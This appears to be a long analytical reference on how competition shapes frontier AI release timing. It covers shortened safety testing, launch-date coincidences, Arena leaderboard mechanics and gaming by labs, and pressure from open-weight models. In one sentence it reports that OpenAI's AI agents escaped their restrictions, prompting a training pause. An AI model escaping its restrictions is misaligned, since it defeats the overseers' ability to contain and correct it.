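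OpenAI's leaders had decided on a May launch for GPT-4 Omni before its safety tests began. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarizes a Washington Post report based on three people familiar with the matter. They said the safety team felt pressure to finish new tests for catastrophic risks in a single week, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests started. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch was stressful. A member of the testing team said practice runs had left enough time to complete the tests.

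These accounts show that OpenAI set a deadline first and then had to fit the testing to it, but they don't show that Google was the reason for the deadline.

### Shorter safety testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which linked the change to competition from Google, Meta and xAI, testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called this "reckless".

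Like OpenAI, Google launched a model before it had finished its safety paperwork. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Google said it had tested the model before release and that more information was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still had not published the card.

The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates how much testing has shortened, because GPT-4 was a big advance on earlier models, while many later models are modest updates. Labs can also reuse tests they have already designed. Shorter testing doesn't show whether a particular rival caused a particular launch. But a lab that tests for a week can respond to a rival within weeks, which it couldn't do if it tested every model for six months.

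OpenAI's written safety policy also takes rivals' launches into account. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI revised the framework that same month to let it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and would have to announce the adjustment publicly.

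### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and it rose to the top of public leaderboards. On December 1, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and AI agents to put more people and computing power into improving ChatGPT.

A few days later, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved up the launch of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to December 9, citing people familiar with the company's plans (Sun, 2025). Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model (aggregoctt, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*). OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

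Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red helped with the release of GPT-5.2, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Other companies had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman wrote the memo.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI clearly did not build GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but Gemini 3 could have led OpenAI to launch a nearly finished model sooner. Simo denied only that the code red was the reason, and competition from Google could have affected the schedule even without the memo. If OpenAI had planned to launch by the end of December, it moved the launch up by at most 20 days.

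Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. OpenAI may therefore have overestimated the threat and given up as much as three weeks of further work as a result. Scientists similarly overestimate what they lose when another team publishes first.

### Near-simultaneous launches in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in early June 2026, and *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026) describes how the US government forced it off the market. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, after delaying it at the government's request because of national security concerns, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). Neither lab released another frontier model for almost two months. In late August, *OpenAI 的中场战事* (凤凰网, 2026),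 an article on a Chinese news site, suggested that Anthropic could wait because it had the best model, but that OpenAI, which was trying to catch up, might not be able to.

OpenAI and Anthropic both launched models in the first days of September. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) counted major launches from four labs in 72 hours, including GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra* reported OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on several benchmarks. OpenAI was evidently watching Anthropic closely, but the comparison is weak evidence that it timed its launch in response, because updating a comparison chart takes much less time than changing a launch date.

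Businesses took to Astra quickly. On September 19, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), another Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times, cited three people who said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. A week earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

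Three days after the Reuters story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol and Luna within about an hour (Schoon, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol & Luna both launch today*). Reuters had not named the model Anthropic was considering. It may have been Opus 5.5, which matched Fable 5.1 on most work at a lower cost, or Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

When Anthropic considered this launch, its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. That lead was apparently not enough to let Anthropic ignore a rival with an equally good model.

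OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, eight days after Fable 5.2. OpenAI told customers that its model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that both models were priced at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. Both labs had cut their prices by 20%, from $10 and $50. OpenAI could easily have matched Fable 5.2's price within eight days, though it couldn't have trained a model in that time.

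Google answered less readily, which suggests that a close rival can't make a lab release a model that isn't ready. The Information reported that Google went into I/O in May 2026 facing the question of whether it could counter Anthropic's dominance in coding. Google did not release a new "pro" version of Gemini there. When Astra and Fable 5.1 arrived in September, it again offered only its smaller, cheaper Flash models. TechRadar's *'Here's another few Flash models'* described users who feared that the next Gemini Pro would never appear.

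### How often would dates match by chance?

Suppose a lab has three rivals that each make six major launches a year on random days, or 18 in total. The seven days from three days before one of the lab's launches to three days after it will contain an average of 18 × 7/365 = 0.35 rival launches. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.35), or about 29%.

The labs' actual launches can be compared with this kind of estimate. These are the main language models that the five leading American labs launched in 2025:

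| Lab | Launches in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3-mini (Jan 31), GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), GPT-4.1 (Apr 14), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Claude 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb 5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) |
| xAI | Grok 3 (Feb 17), Grok 4 (Jul 9), Grok 4.1 (Nov 17) |
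| Meta | Llama 4 (Apr 5) |

In 2025, three pairs of launches by different labs were no more than three days apart: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, and Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. That is about as many as chance would produce. The year's 19 launches form 134 pairs from different labs, and if the dates were random, each pair would have a 7/365 chance of being that close. There would then be an average of 2.6 close pairs a year, and three or more in nearly half of all years. The count depends on which models are important enough to include, but the list would have to change a lot to produce a clear pattern.

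Same-day launches can also easily happen by chance. If four labs each make six launches a year on random working days, at least two labs will launch on the same day in more than half of all years. Labs also tend to announce models at similar times of day. If they all launched at random times within the same four-hour period, 44% of same-day launches would be within an hour of each other. The coincidence on September 22, 2026 is therefore weak evidence by itself that labs time their launches to answer each other.

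Four labs launching within 72 hours is much harder to explain by chance. If each lab made six launches a year, chance alone would produce such a cluster in well under 1% of years. But The CODEW's four launches included Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model. If smaller models count, each lab might make 15 launches a year, and the chance of such a cluster in a given year rises to roughly 10%. The two months of quiet beforehand may also have left several labs with models ready to release.

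This kind of test can miss real responses. GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, far outside the three-day limit. Extending the limit to 23 days wouldn't help, because with 18 rival launches a year, 68% of launches would fall within 23 days after a rival's by chance. For the eight-day gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure is 33%. Some labs may also avoid a rival's launch day so that their own model gets more attention. If some labs seek out the same dates and others avoid them, the two effects could cancel out and make launch dates look random overall.

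### Evidence that a lab moved a date

To show that a lab hurried a launch because of a rival, you need the original date, the new date and the reason for the change. Of the episodes in the first table, only GPT-5.2 comes close to having all three. The insiders' account of ChatGPT includes an order to hurry but no original date, and the Reuters story about Anthropic in September 2026 includes a motive but neither a date nor the name of a model. The table still overstates how often such evidence exists, because it includes the best-documented cases and most launches have no public evidence of this kind.

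Executives rarely admit to hurrying, but in January 2025 Altman responded to DeepSeek's R1 model by saying that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

Labs have good reasons not to admit that they hurried a launch to answer a rival, since they would sound worried and careless. Insiders can also mislead reporters, because an employee who wanted more time may blame the rival for a deadline that managers set for several reasons. Even a confirmed change of date may not be a response to a rival. The Verge's report, which techyes reposted, notes that OpenAI's planned dates often change because of development problems or a shortage of servers, as well as rivals' announcements.

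### Chips, calendars and investors

Labs could launch at similar times because they have similar schedules. When a new generation of AI chips arrives, several labs can begin larger training runs within months of each other, so their models may be ready in the same season. But training runs vary in length, and Google mostly uses chips of its own design, so chip releases can't explain launches on the same day.

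Conferences and holidays give labs specific dates to aim for. Google saves announcements for I/O every May, and many labs try to launch before the December holidays. DeepSeek and Moonshot both released models nine days before the Lunar New Year in 2025, when much of China stops work. Labs that follow the same calendar can therefore launch close together without reacting to each other.

The need for money is harder to separate from rivalry. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) described how, by October 2024, OpenAI was becoming a product-focused company that needed to please investors. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI filed for stock market listings a week apart, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 soon afterwards. A lab would want an impressive new model before a listing even if it had no competitors.

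But investors judge a lab partly by comparing it with its rivals. In September 2026, Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, a company that manages corporate expenses, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. Some investors told Reuters they were reconsidering Anthropic's position as a result. Others weren't worried, because they expected labs to keep overtaking each other and large companies to be slow to switch. If Anthropic did hurry a launch to reassure the worried investors, its upcoming listing had made it more sensitive to an existing rival.

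OpenAI's behavior is some evidence that stock market listings were not the main cause. Altman confirmed on September 12 that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, but the company still launched new models ten days later and again in November.

### Did launches speed up as the leaders drew level?

By the standard used for the 2025 table, the same five labs made about 11 major launches in 2023: two from OpenAI, three each from Google and Anthropic, two from Meta and one from xAI. In 2025 they made 19. The gap between the leaders also shrank over this period, from GPT-4's year-long lead to much shorter ones.

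This fits the idea that close rivals make labs release more often, but the labs also had more money, staff and computing power. They had learned to improve an existing model with further training, so they could sell several versions of it instead of waiting for a completely new one. When each launch takes less work, even a lab with no rivals would launch smaller improvements more often.

In 2026, the labs stayed close but did not consistently release faster. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6, but took almost 11 weeks to follow it with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about 10 weeks after that. Safety problems slowed OpenAI down. According to the article on 凤凰网, OpenAI had paused training of its more powerful models after its AI agents escaped their restrictions, and Astra had to wait for new safety measures even though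 OpenAI was behind Anthropic at the time.

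## Do public leaderboards hurry releases?

Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped public leaderboards in November 2025, and OpenAI declared a "code red" within two weeks. If labs care that much about first place, leaderboards could lead them to release models sooner.

### Ranking models by votes

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, which the site picks and labels A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A or B, calling it a tie, or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it.

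*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena rates models using a statistical method called Bradley-Terry, which accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. Ranking models by how often they win would favor those that faced weak opponents. Leaving ties aside, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Arena chooses the ratings that best fit the votes. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every model would leave the predictions unchanged.

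In the second week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1526 points and Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 1507, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. For a gap of about 20 points, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−20/400)) = 0.529, so voters who pick a winner should prefer Gemini about 53 times in 100.

A lead that small takes many votes to confirm. The last column below gives the number of direct votes between two models needed to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of the lead.

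| Lead in points | Chance that the leader wins a vote | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 150 | 70.3% | 23 |

In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on a public leaderboard with 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second with 1505 ± 4, IT之家 reported. Nearly 100,000 votes on the two models were not enough to show which was better.

On a fixed test such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, every model gets the same problems and is scored on how many it solves. A rival's launch doesn't change a model's score, and no rival can beat a perfect score. Arena's ratings have no maximum, so a lab can always lose first place there. Even a fixed test may not produce a clear winner. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% on the standard setup, where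 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The model in first place is also more likely than the others to have had a lucky run. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that in 12 of them, several models were statistically tied for the lead.

Votes can also rank models very differently from a composite index. Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch AI's index, but it entered Arena's general ranking in seventh place with 1503 points, level with the older Opus 4.6, according to IT之家. Most Arena visitors probably don't ask questions hard enough to show the difference.

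### Why a ranking might hurry a lab

Arena ranks only models that the public can use, with one exception. Under its rules as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a lab can get a preliminary score before launch if it publicly promises to release the same model within two weeks. If it misses the deadline, Arena removes the model from the list. An undated version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adds that access has to be global. A model under restricted access, such as Claude Mythos Preview, would not qualify. So a lab can't hold first place with a model that it keeps to itself. But the two-week deadline can't speed up a release by much, because only a lab that is almost ready to launch would promise to meet it.

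The ranking also shows everyone differences that are too small for users to notice. In the third week of November, the models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other.

Whether this pressure requires a close rival depends on what the lab wants. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model labs as trying to win as many comparisons as possible. The size of such a lab's lead hardly matters, because ten more points add 1.4 percentage points to its chance of beating an equal rival and still add 1.2 when it is already 150 points ahead. A lab that only wants to be first gains a lot from ten points if it is five points behind, and nothing if it is fifty points ahead. Leaderboards therefore put much more pressure on labs with close rivals only if those labs care about first place itself.

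There are signs that public leaderboards hurry releases. Singh and colleagues point to one week in November 2024, when an experimental version of Google's Gemini reached the top on the 14th, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another experimental Gemini took the lead back the next day. Google can't have built that last model overnight, so it must have had it ready, and the leaderboard may well have affected when Google published it. But these were experimental versions and updates, which cost far less to launch than a new flagship model.

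Labs also pay for this kind of testing. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. This revenue shows how much labs value the feedback, but not how much they would pay to be first. Arena therefore earns its money from evaluating the kind of models it ranks.

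### What is first place worth?

The evidence is thin, and most of it suggests that first place brings in little business by itself.

Raman and colleagues matched Arena's ratings with usage on OpenRouter and found that models within 150 points of the leader received 70% of the tokens. This is weak evidence of a large reward for being near the top, because 150 points is a very wide band. In late November 2026, the model in 29th place was only 45 points behind the leader. Usage also spread across more developers as the ratings converged. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%. The number of developers with a substantial share of OpenRouter's traffic, measured by an index of concentration, grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. Raman and colleagues don't claim that ratings caused any of this.

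In Zhang and colleagues' demand formula, customers respond to capability, with no bonus for being first. An advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation multiplies the odds that a customer picks a model by about 1.3, whether it moves the model from second place to first or from twelfth to eleventh. Their launch data don't show a sudden penalty for having a new rival either. An existing model's share of revenue fell by about 23% in the four weeks after another lab released a comparable model, and by about 21% in four-week periods without such a launch. There were only 310 periods without a launch, and a comparable launch isn't the same as losing first place, but the decline looks more like a steady loss than a reaction to any one rival.

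Customers don't always follow the ranking. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought in most of OpenRouter's revenue in early 2025, but that April The Decoder noted that Arena ranked both this model and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, below older systems such as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that no single model dominates across different uses, which would explain why an overall ranking is a poor guide for a buyer with a particular job in mind.

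OpenRouter's customers are developers who can easily test models themselves. People choosing a chatbot app and some investors may rely more on headlines, but there are no comparable data on either group. When investors reconsidered Anthropic's position in September 2026, the figures in the news were about business spending, not leaderboard rankings.

### Private tests

A lab can enter unreleased models on Arena under code names, which LMArena describes as a way for companies to learn what to release. The lab can then see roughly where a model would rank before deciding whether to launch it. This could delay some releases, because a lab that cares about rank might hold back a model that would come fifth.

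Singh and colleagues examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Between January and March 2025 they found 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. A lab that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will on average publish too high a score, because it is partly choosing the luckiest version. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

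Singh and colleagues also found that labs with many models on Arena collected far more data from it. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. The data are useful for training. When they trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena disputed much of this. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every lab, that the two identical copies had scored within the margin of error of each other, and that the related test used an AI judge instead of human voters. Cohere, where several of the researchers worked, had itself tested nine unreleased models on the site in 2025.

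The biggest disagreement was about how much a lab can gain from testing many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These can't both be right, since testing more versions should give a bigger gain. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports Arena. With 3,000 votes on each of 50 identical copies, the highest score would be about 14 points too high on average. Arena was right that luck adds little to a score, but 14 points was the whole gap between first place and third in late November 2026, so Singh and colleagues were also right that luck can change who is first.

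Labs can also affect ranks by adding copies of a model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model to a vote-based ranking could move another model from 19th place to fourth.

### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. Willison recorded that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not to the model people could download. In a statement he reposted, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that voters had judged, changed its rules, and added the downloadable model, which ranked 32nd. On Epoch AI's index, which doesn't depend on votes, the downloadable model was 15th of 101 models at launch.

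Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview that month (Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*) that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the leaderboard. He also said that optimizing too much for such rankings "has led us astray", because it hadn't produced the products people used most. As he left Meta, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. LeCun also said that Zuckerberg then "basically sidelined" Meta's generative AI group (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*).

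This shows that a lab under pressure to rank well can tune a model for voters, which is much quicker than building a better one. It doesn't suggest that Meta hurried the launch to get a better rank.

As of 2026, Arena's rules prohibit what Meta did. A lab must confirm in writing that a model with an early score is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Labs must also keep a new model available for at least 30 days. Arena treats scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in after launch. But labs can still test several versions privately, and Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' proposals to publish every private score and limit each lab to about three versions at a time.

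### Showing a lead without releasing the model

The main objection to the idea that rankings force releases is that labs can show off a model outside Arena. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 had scored up to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle test on which GPT-4o had managed 5%. OpenAI got credit for a big advance while only outside testers could use the model. Altman said a smaller version, o3-mini, would come out around the end of January and o3 shortly after. OpenAI launched o3-mini on time, but in February Altman said it would no longer sell o3 separately. He reversed that decision in April, and o3 came out on April 16, almost four months after the announcement. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that the released model was not the one OpenAI had shown, and scored the released version at 53% on its medium setting.

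Publishing early scores for o3 seems to have let OpenAI take its time releasing the model. The scores helped less once a rival had a competing model available. DeepSeek launched R1 a month after the scores came out, and Altman then promised to speed up some releases.

Mathematical proofs are an even better way to show a lead, because anyone with the right training can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about points in a plane, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the result. In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, according to The Quantum Insider. Both results showed what the labs' non-public models could do,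 but a proof gives little evidence of how often a model succeeds, what it costs to run, or how well it would do a customer's work.

A display like this can impress investors, governments and possible recruits, but it can't bring in sales. It relieves the pressure to release only if it persuades customers to stay. In this reference's opening example, a lab with a close rival gained $800 million from releasing, at a cost of $600 million. That gain included a 60% chance of avoiding a $1 billion loss. If showing the model persuaded 40% of the customers who would have left to wait for its release, the possible loss would fall to $600 million. Releasing would then be worth only $560 million, and the lab should hold the model back.

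But rivals see the display too. If it led the close rival to hurry and made its launch certain, releasing would again be worth $800 million to the lab. This risk is smaller for a lab far ahead, because its rivals may have nothing ready to launch even if they hurry.

A lab can also respond to a close rival's public demonstration with one of its own. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that OpenAI published its own proof the same day.

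## Do open-weight models force closed labs to release?

An unreleased model can impress investors, but a lab's income depends on what it sells. Many of its customers could instead use open-weight models, which anyone can run for little more than the cost of computing. A closed lab, which keeps its model's parameters private, can charge more than that only if its model is better. As open models improve, the price it can charge for its current model falls, which seems to force it to release a better one. But releasing a model also gives the makers of open models something to copy.

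### What a closed lab can charge

Suppose that either model costs $10 a month to run for one customer, and that the customer gets $4 of value a month from each extra point of quality. The highest premium a closed lab can charge above its running costs is then:

premium = value per point × (closed model's quality − open model's quality)

If the open model gains 2 points a month, the premium disappears after five months and returns when the lab releases something better:

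| Month | Closed model | Open model | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 100 | $40 |
| 3 | 110 | 106 | $16 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | $0 |
| 5, after a new release | 122 | 110 | $48 |

The new model adds $48 a month here, the same amount it would have added in month 0, when it would have raised the premium from $40 to $88. If the lab waits until the open model reaches 116, the new model earns only $24. So a better open model takes away the income the lab relied on while it waited, without making a release more profitable. A lab that needs a premium of $30 to pay for research and satisfy its investors can hold the new model back for about five weeks. A lab with profits from another business, as Google has, can wait longer.

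A closed rival with an equally good model limits a lab's prices more than a weaker open model does. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level in December 2026, so each has more to fear from the other than from open models. Open models matter more to a lab that is well ahead of its closed rivals, because its lead over its nearest rival, open or closed, can't be longer than its lead over the best open model.

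### DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

The Chinese lab DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. A week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in the US App Store, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*. The next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to speed up some releases, in a post reproduced in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. VentureBeat reported that he also expected OpenAI to "maintain less of a lead" than in previous years.

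OpenAI launched o3-mini three days after the post, but Altman had announced that timing before R1 came out. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) noted that the larger o3 was still unreleased.

R1 may have affected the terms on which OpenAI offered o3-mini, the first reasoning model that people could use in ChatGPT for free. McKay, in *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini*, put its price per token at 93% below o1's, which made it competitive with R1. But o3-mini was a small model that replaced o1-mini, so comparing it with the full-size o1 makes the price cut look bigger than it was. DeepSeek's success in the App Store also came from an app that it ran itself, so an equally good closed model that was also free might have alarmed OpenAI as much.

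After DeepSeek released R1, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. On August 5, 2025, the company published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger model as nearly equal to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI was already selling, and presents open models as a complement to the ones it hosts. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) points out that OpenAI was keeping its most valuable technology to itself.

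Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 on its capabilities index, compared with 147 for o4-mini and 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later as a closed model. Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B, from July, scores 146, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. OpenAI therefore responded to the open models with one that was no better, more than six months after R1. The episode shows that open competition can lead a closed lab to release the weights of a second-tier model, but it is poor evidence that such competition makes a lab release its best one.

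### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first time a closed model on sale reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. R1 was 130 days behind at launch, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 95 days behind. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026.

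The lag then grows by a day every day until the next open model arrives. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best internal models is probably longer.

Other estimates of the lag differ. Epoch AI once estimated the average at three months, and later put it at four for 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The analysis also found the gap was smallest around the time of R1, while Raschka puts R1 further behind than either Kimi model.

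Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days after Moonshot published Kimi, a model as good as Fable 5.1. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the date because of Kimi, although the timing seems to fit the last row of the table above. Anthropic also cut its price by 20%, even though a wider lead over open models should have let it charge more. Competition from OpenAI is a more likely reason for the cut.

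### Who uses open models, and for what?

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that use Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen want to limit the use of Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress how common it is, but they had documents and briefings from the companies.

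Most of the work they describe is routine. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarize some 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Quartz (2026) reported that DoorDash gave lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. The company's researchers had found that both Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models they had been using. Anthropic's old models no longer justified their higher price for DoorDash, and Anthropic could keep the business only with a new one.

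Customers who leave can also be slow to come back. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had built into a larger system could take six months. A closed lab therefore has some reason to release a better model before its customers switch.

Usage figures exaggerate the threat to closed labs' income. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites an OpenRouter study in which Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of use in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But these figures count tokens, and a token from a cheap model brings in much less money than one from an expensive model.

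Running an open model takes work too. A survey in the Mozilla report found that developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. More developers named the cost of computing (27%) and the complexity of running a model (23%) as problems than named poor performance (17%). Mozilla has long promoted open software, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these difficulties. If avoiding them is worth $8 a month to a customer, a closed lab can charge $8 a month more for a model that is no better.

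### Easy work and hard work

The formula assumes that every point of quality is worth the same to a customer, which is often wrong. *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* (Lorica, 2026) argues that an open model only has to be good enough, and that a lead of about four months matters less when a cheaper model can already do the job. If a model scoring 95 can summarize a support call perfectly well, a closed lab can't charge extra for one scoring 110, and releasing one that scores 122 won't restore the premium.

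Hard tasks are different because a weaker model may not be able to do them at all. Suppose a task is worth $500 and only a model scoring at least 108 can do it. While the best open model scores 106, the closed lab can charge close to $500. When the open model reaches 108, the premium disappears almost at once. A lab several months ahead can therefore earn a lot from its most demanding customers, but with little warning of when that income will end.

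Mozilla estimated which tasks only closed models can do, using METR's data on the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Open models trailed by about 4.4 months. The length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. At the time, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours. Mozilla concluded that both kinds of model could do tasks under eight hours, only closed models could do those of 8 to 12 hours, and neither could do longer ones. These cutoffs are too sharp, because a model that succeeds half the time at 12-hour tasks still fails at some shorter ones and succeeds at some longer ones. But the estimate does show that a four-month lead may be worth paying for only on a narrow range of tasks.

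By the same estimate, open models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely if part of their progress comes from copying closed models, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

Closed models had a clearer lead in professional work. On one test, Claude Fable 5 was rated 92 points above Kimi K3, which on a scale like Arena's would mean winning 63 of 100 comparisons. Prices also suggest that some customers pay for qualities that a general index doesn't measure. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. Fable 5 cost more than three times as much as an open model that scored two points lower.

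Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, while closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. If so, open models will put more pressure on closed labs to cut prices on their cheap models than to release their best models sooner.

### Copying a released model

Distillation gives a closed lab a reason to withhold a new model. If rivals train open models on its outputs, the release improves the free alternatives to the lab's own product.

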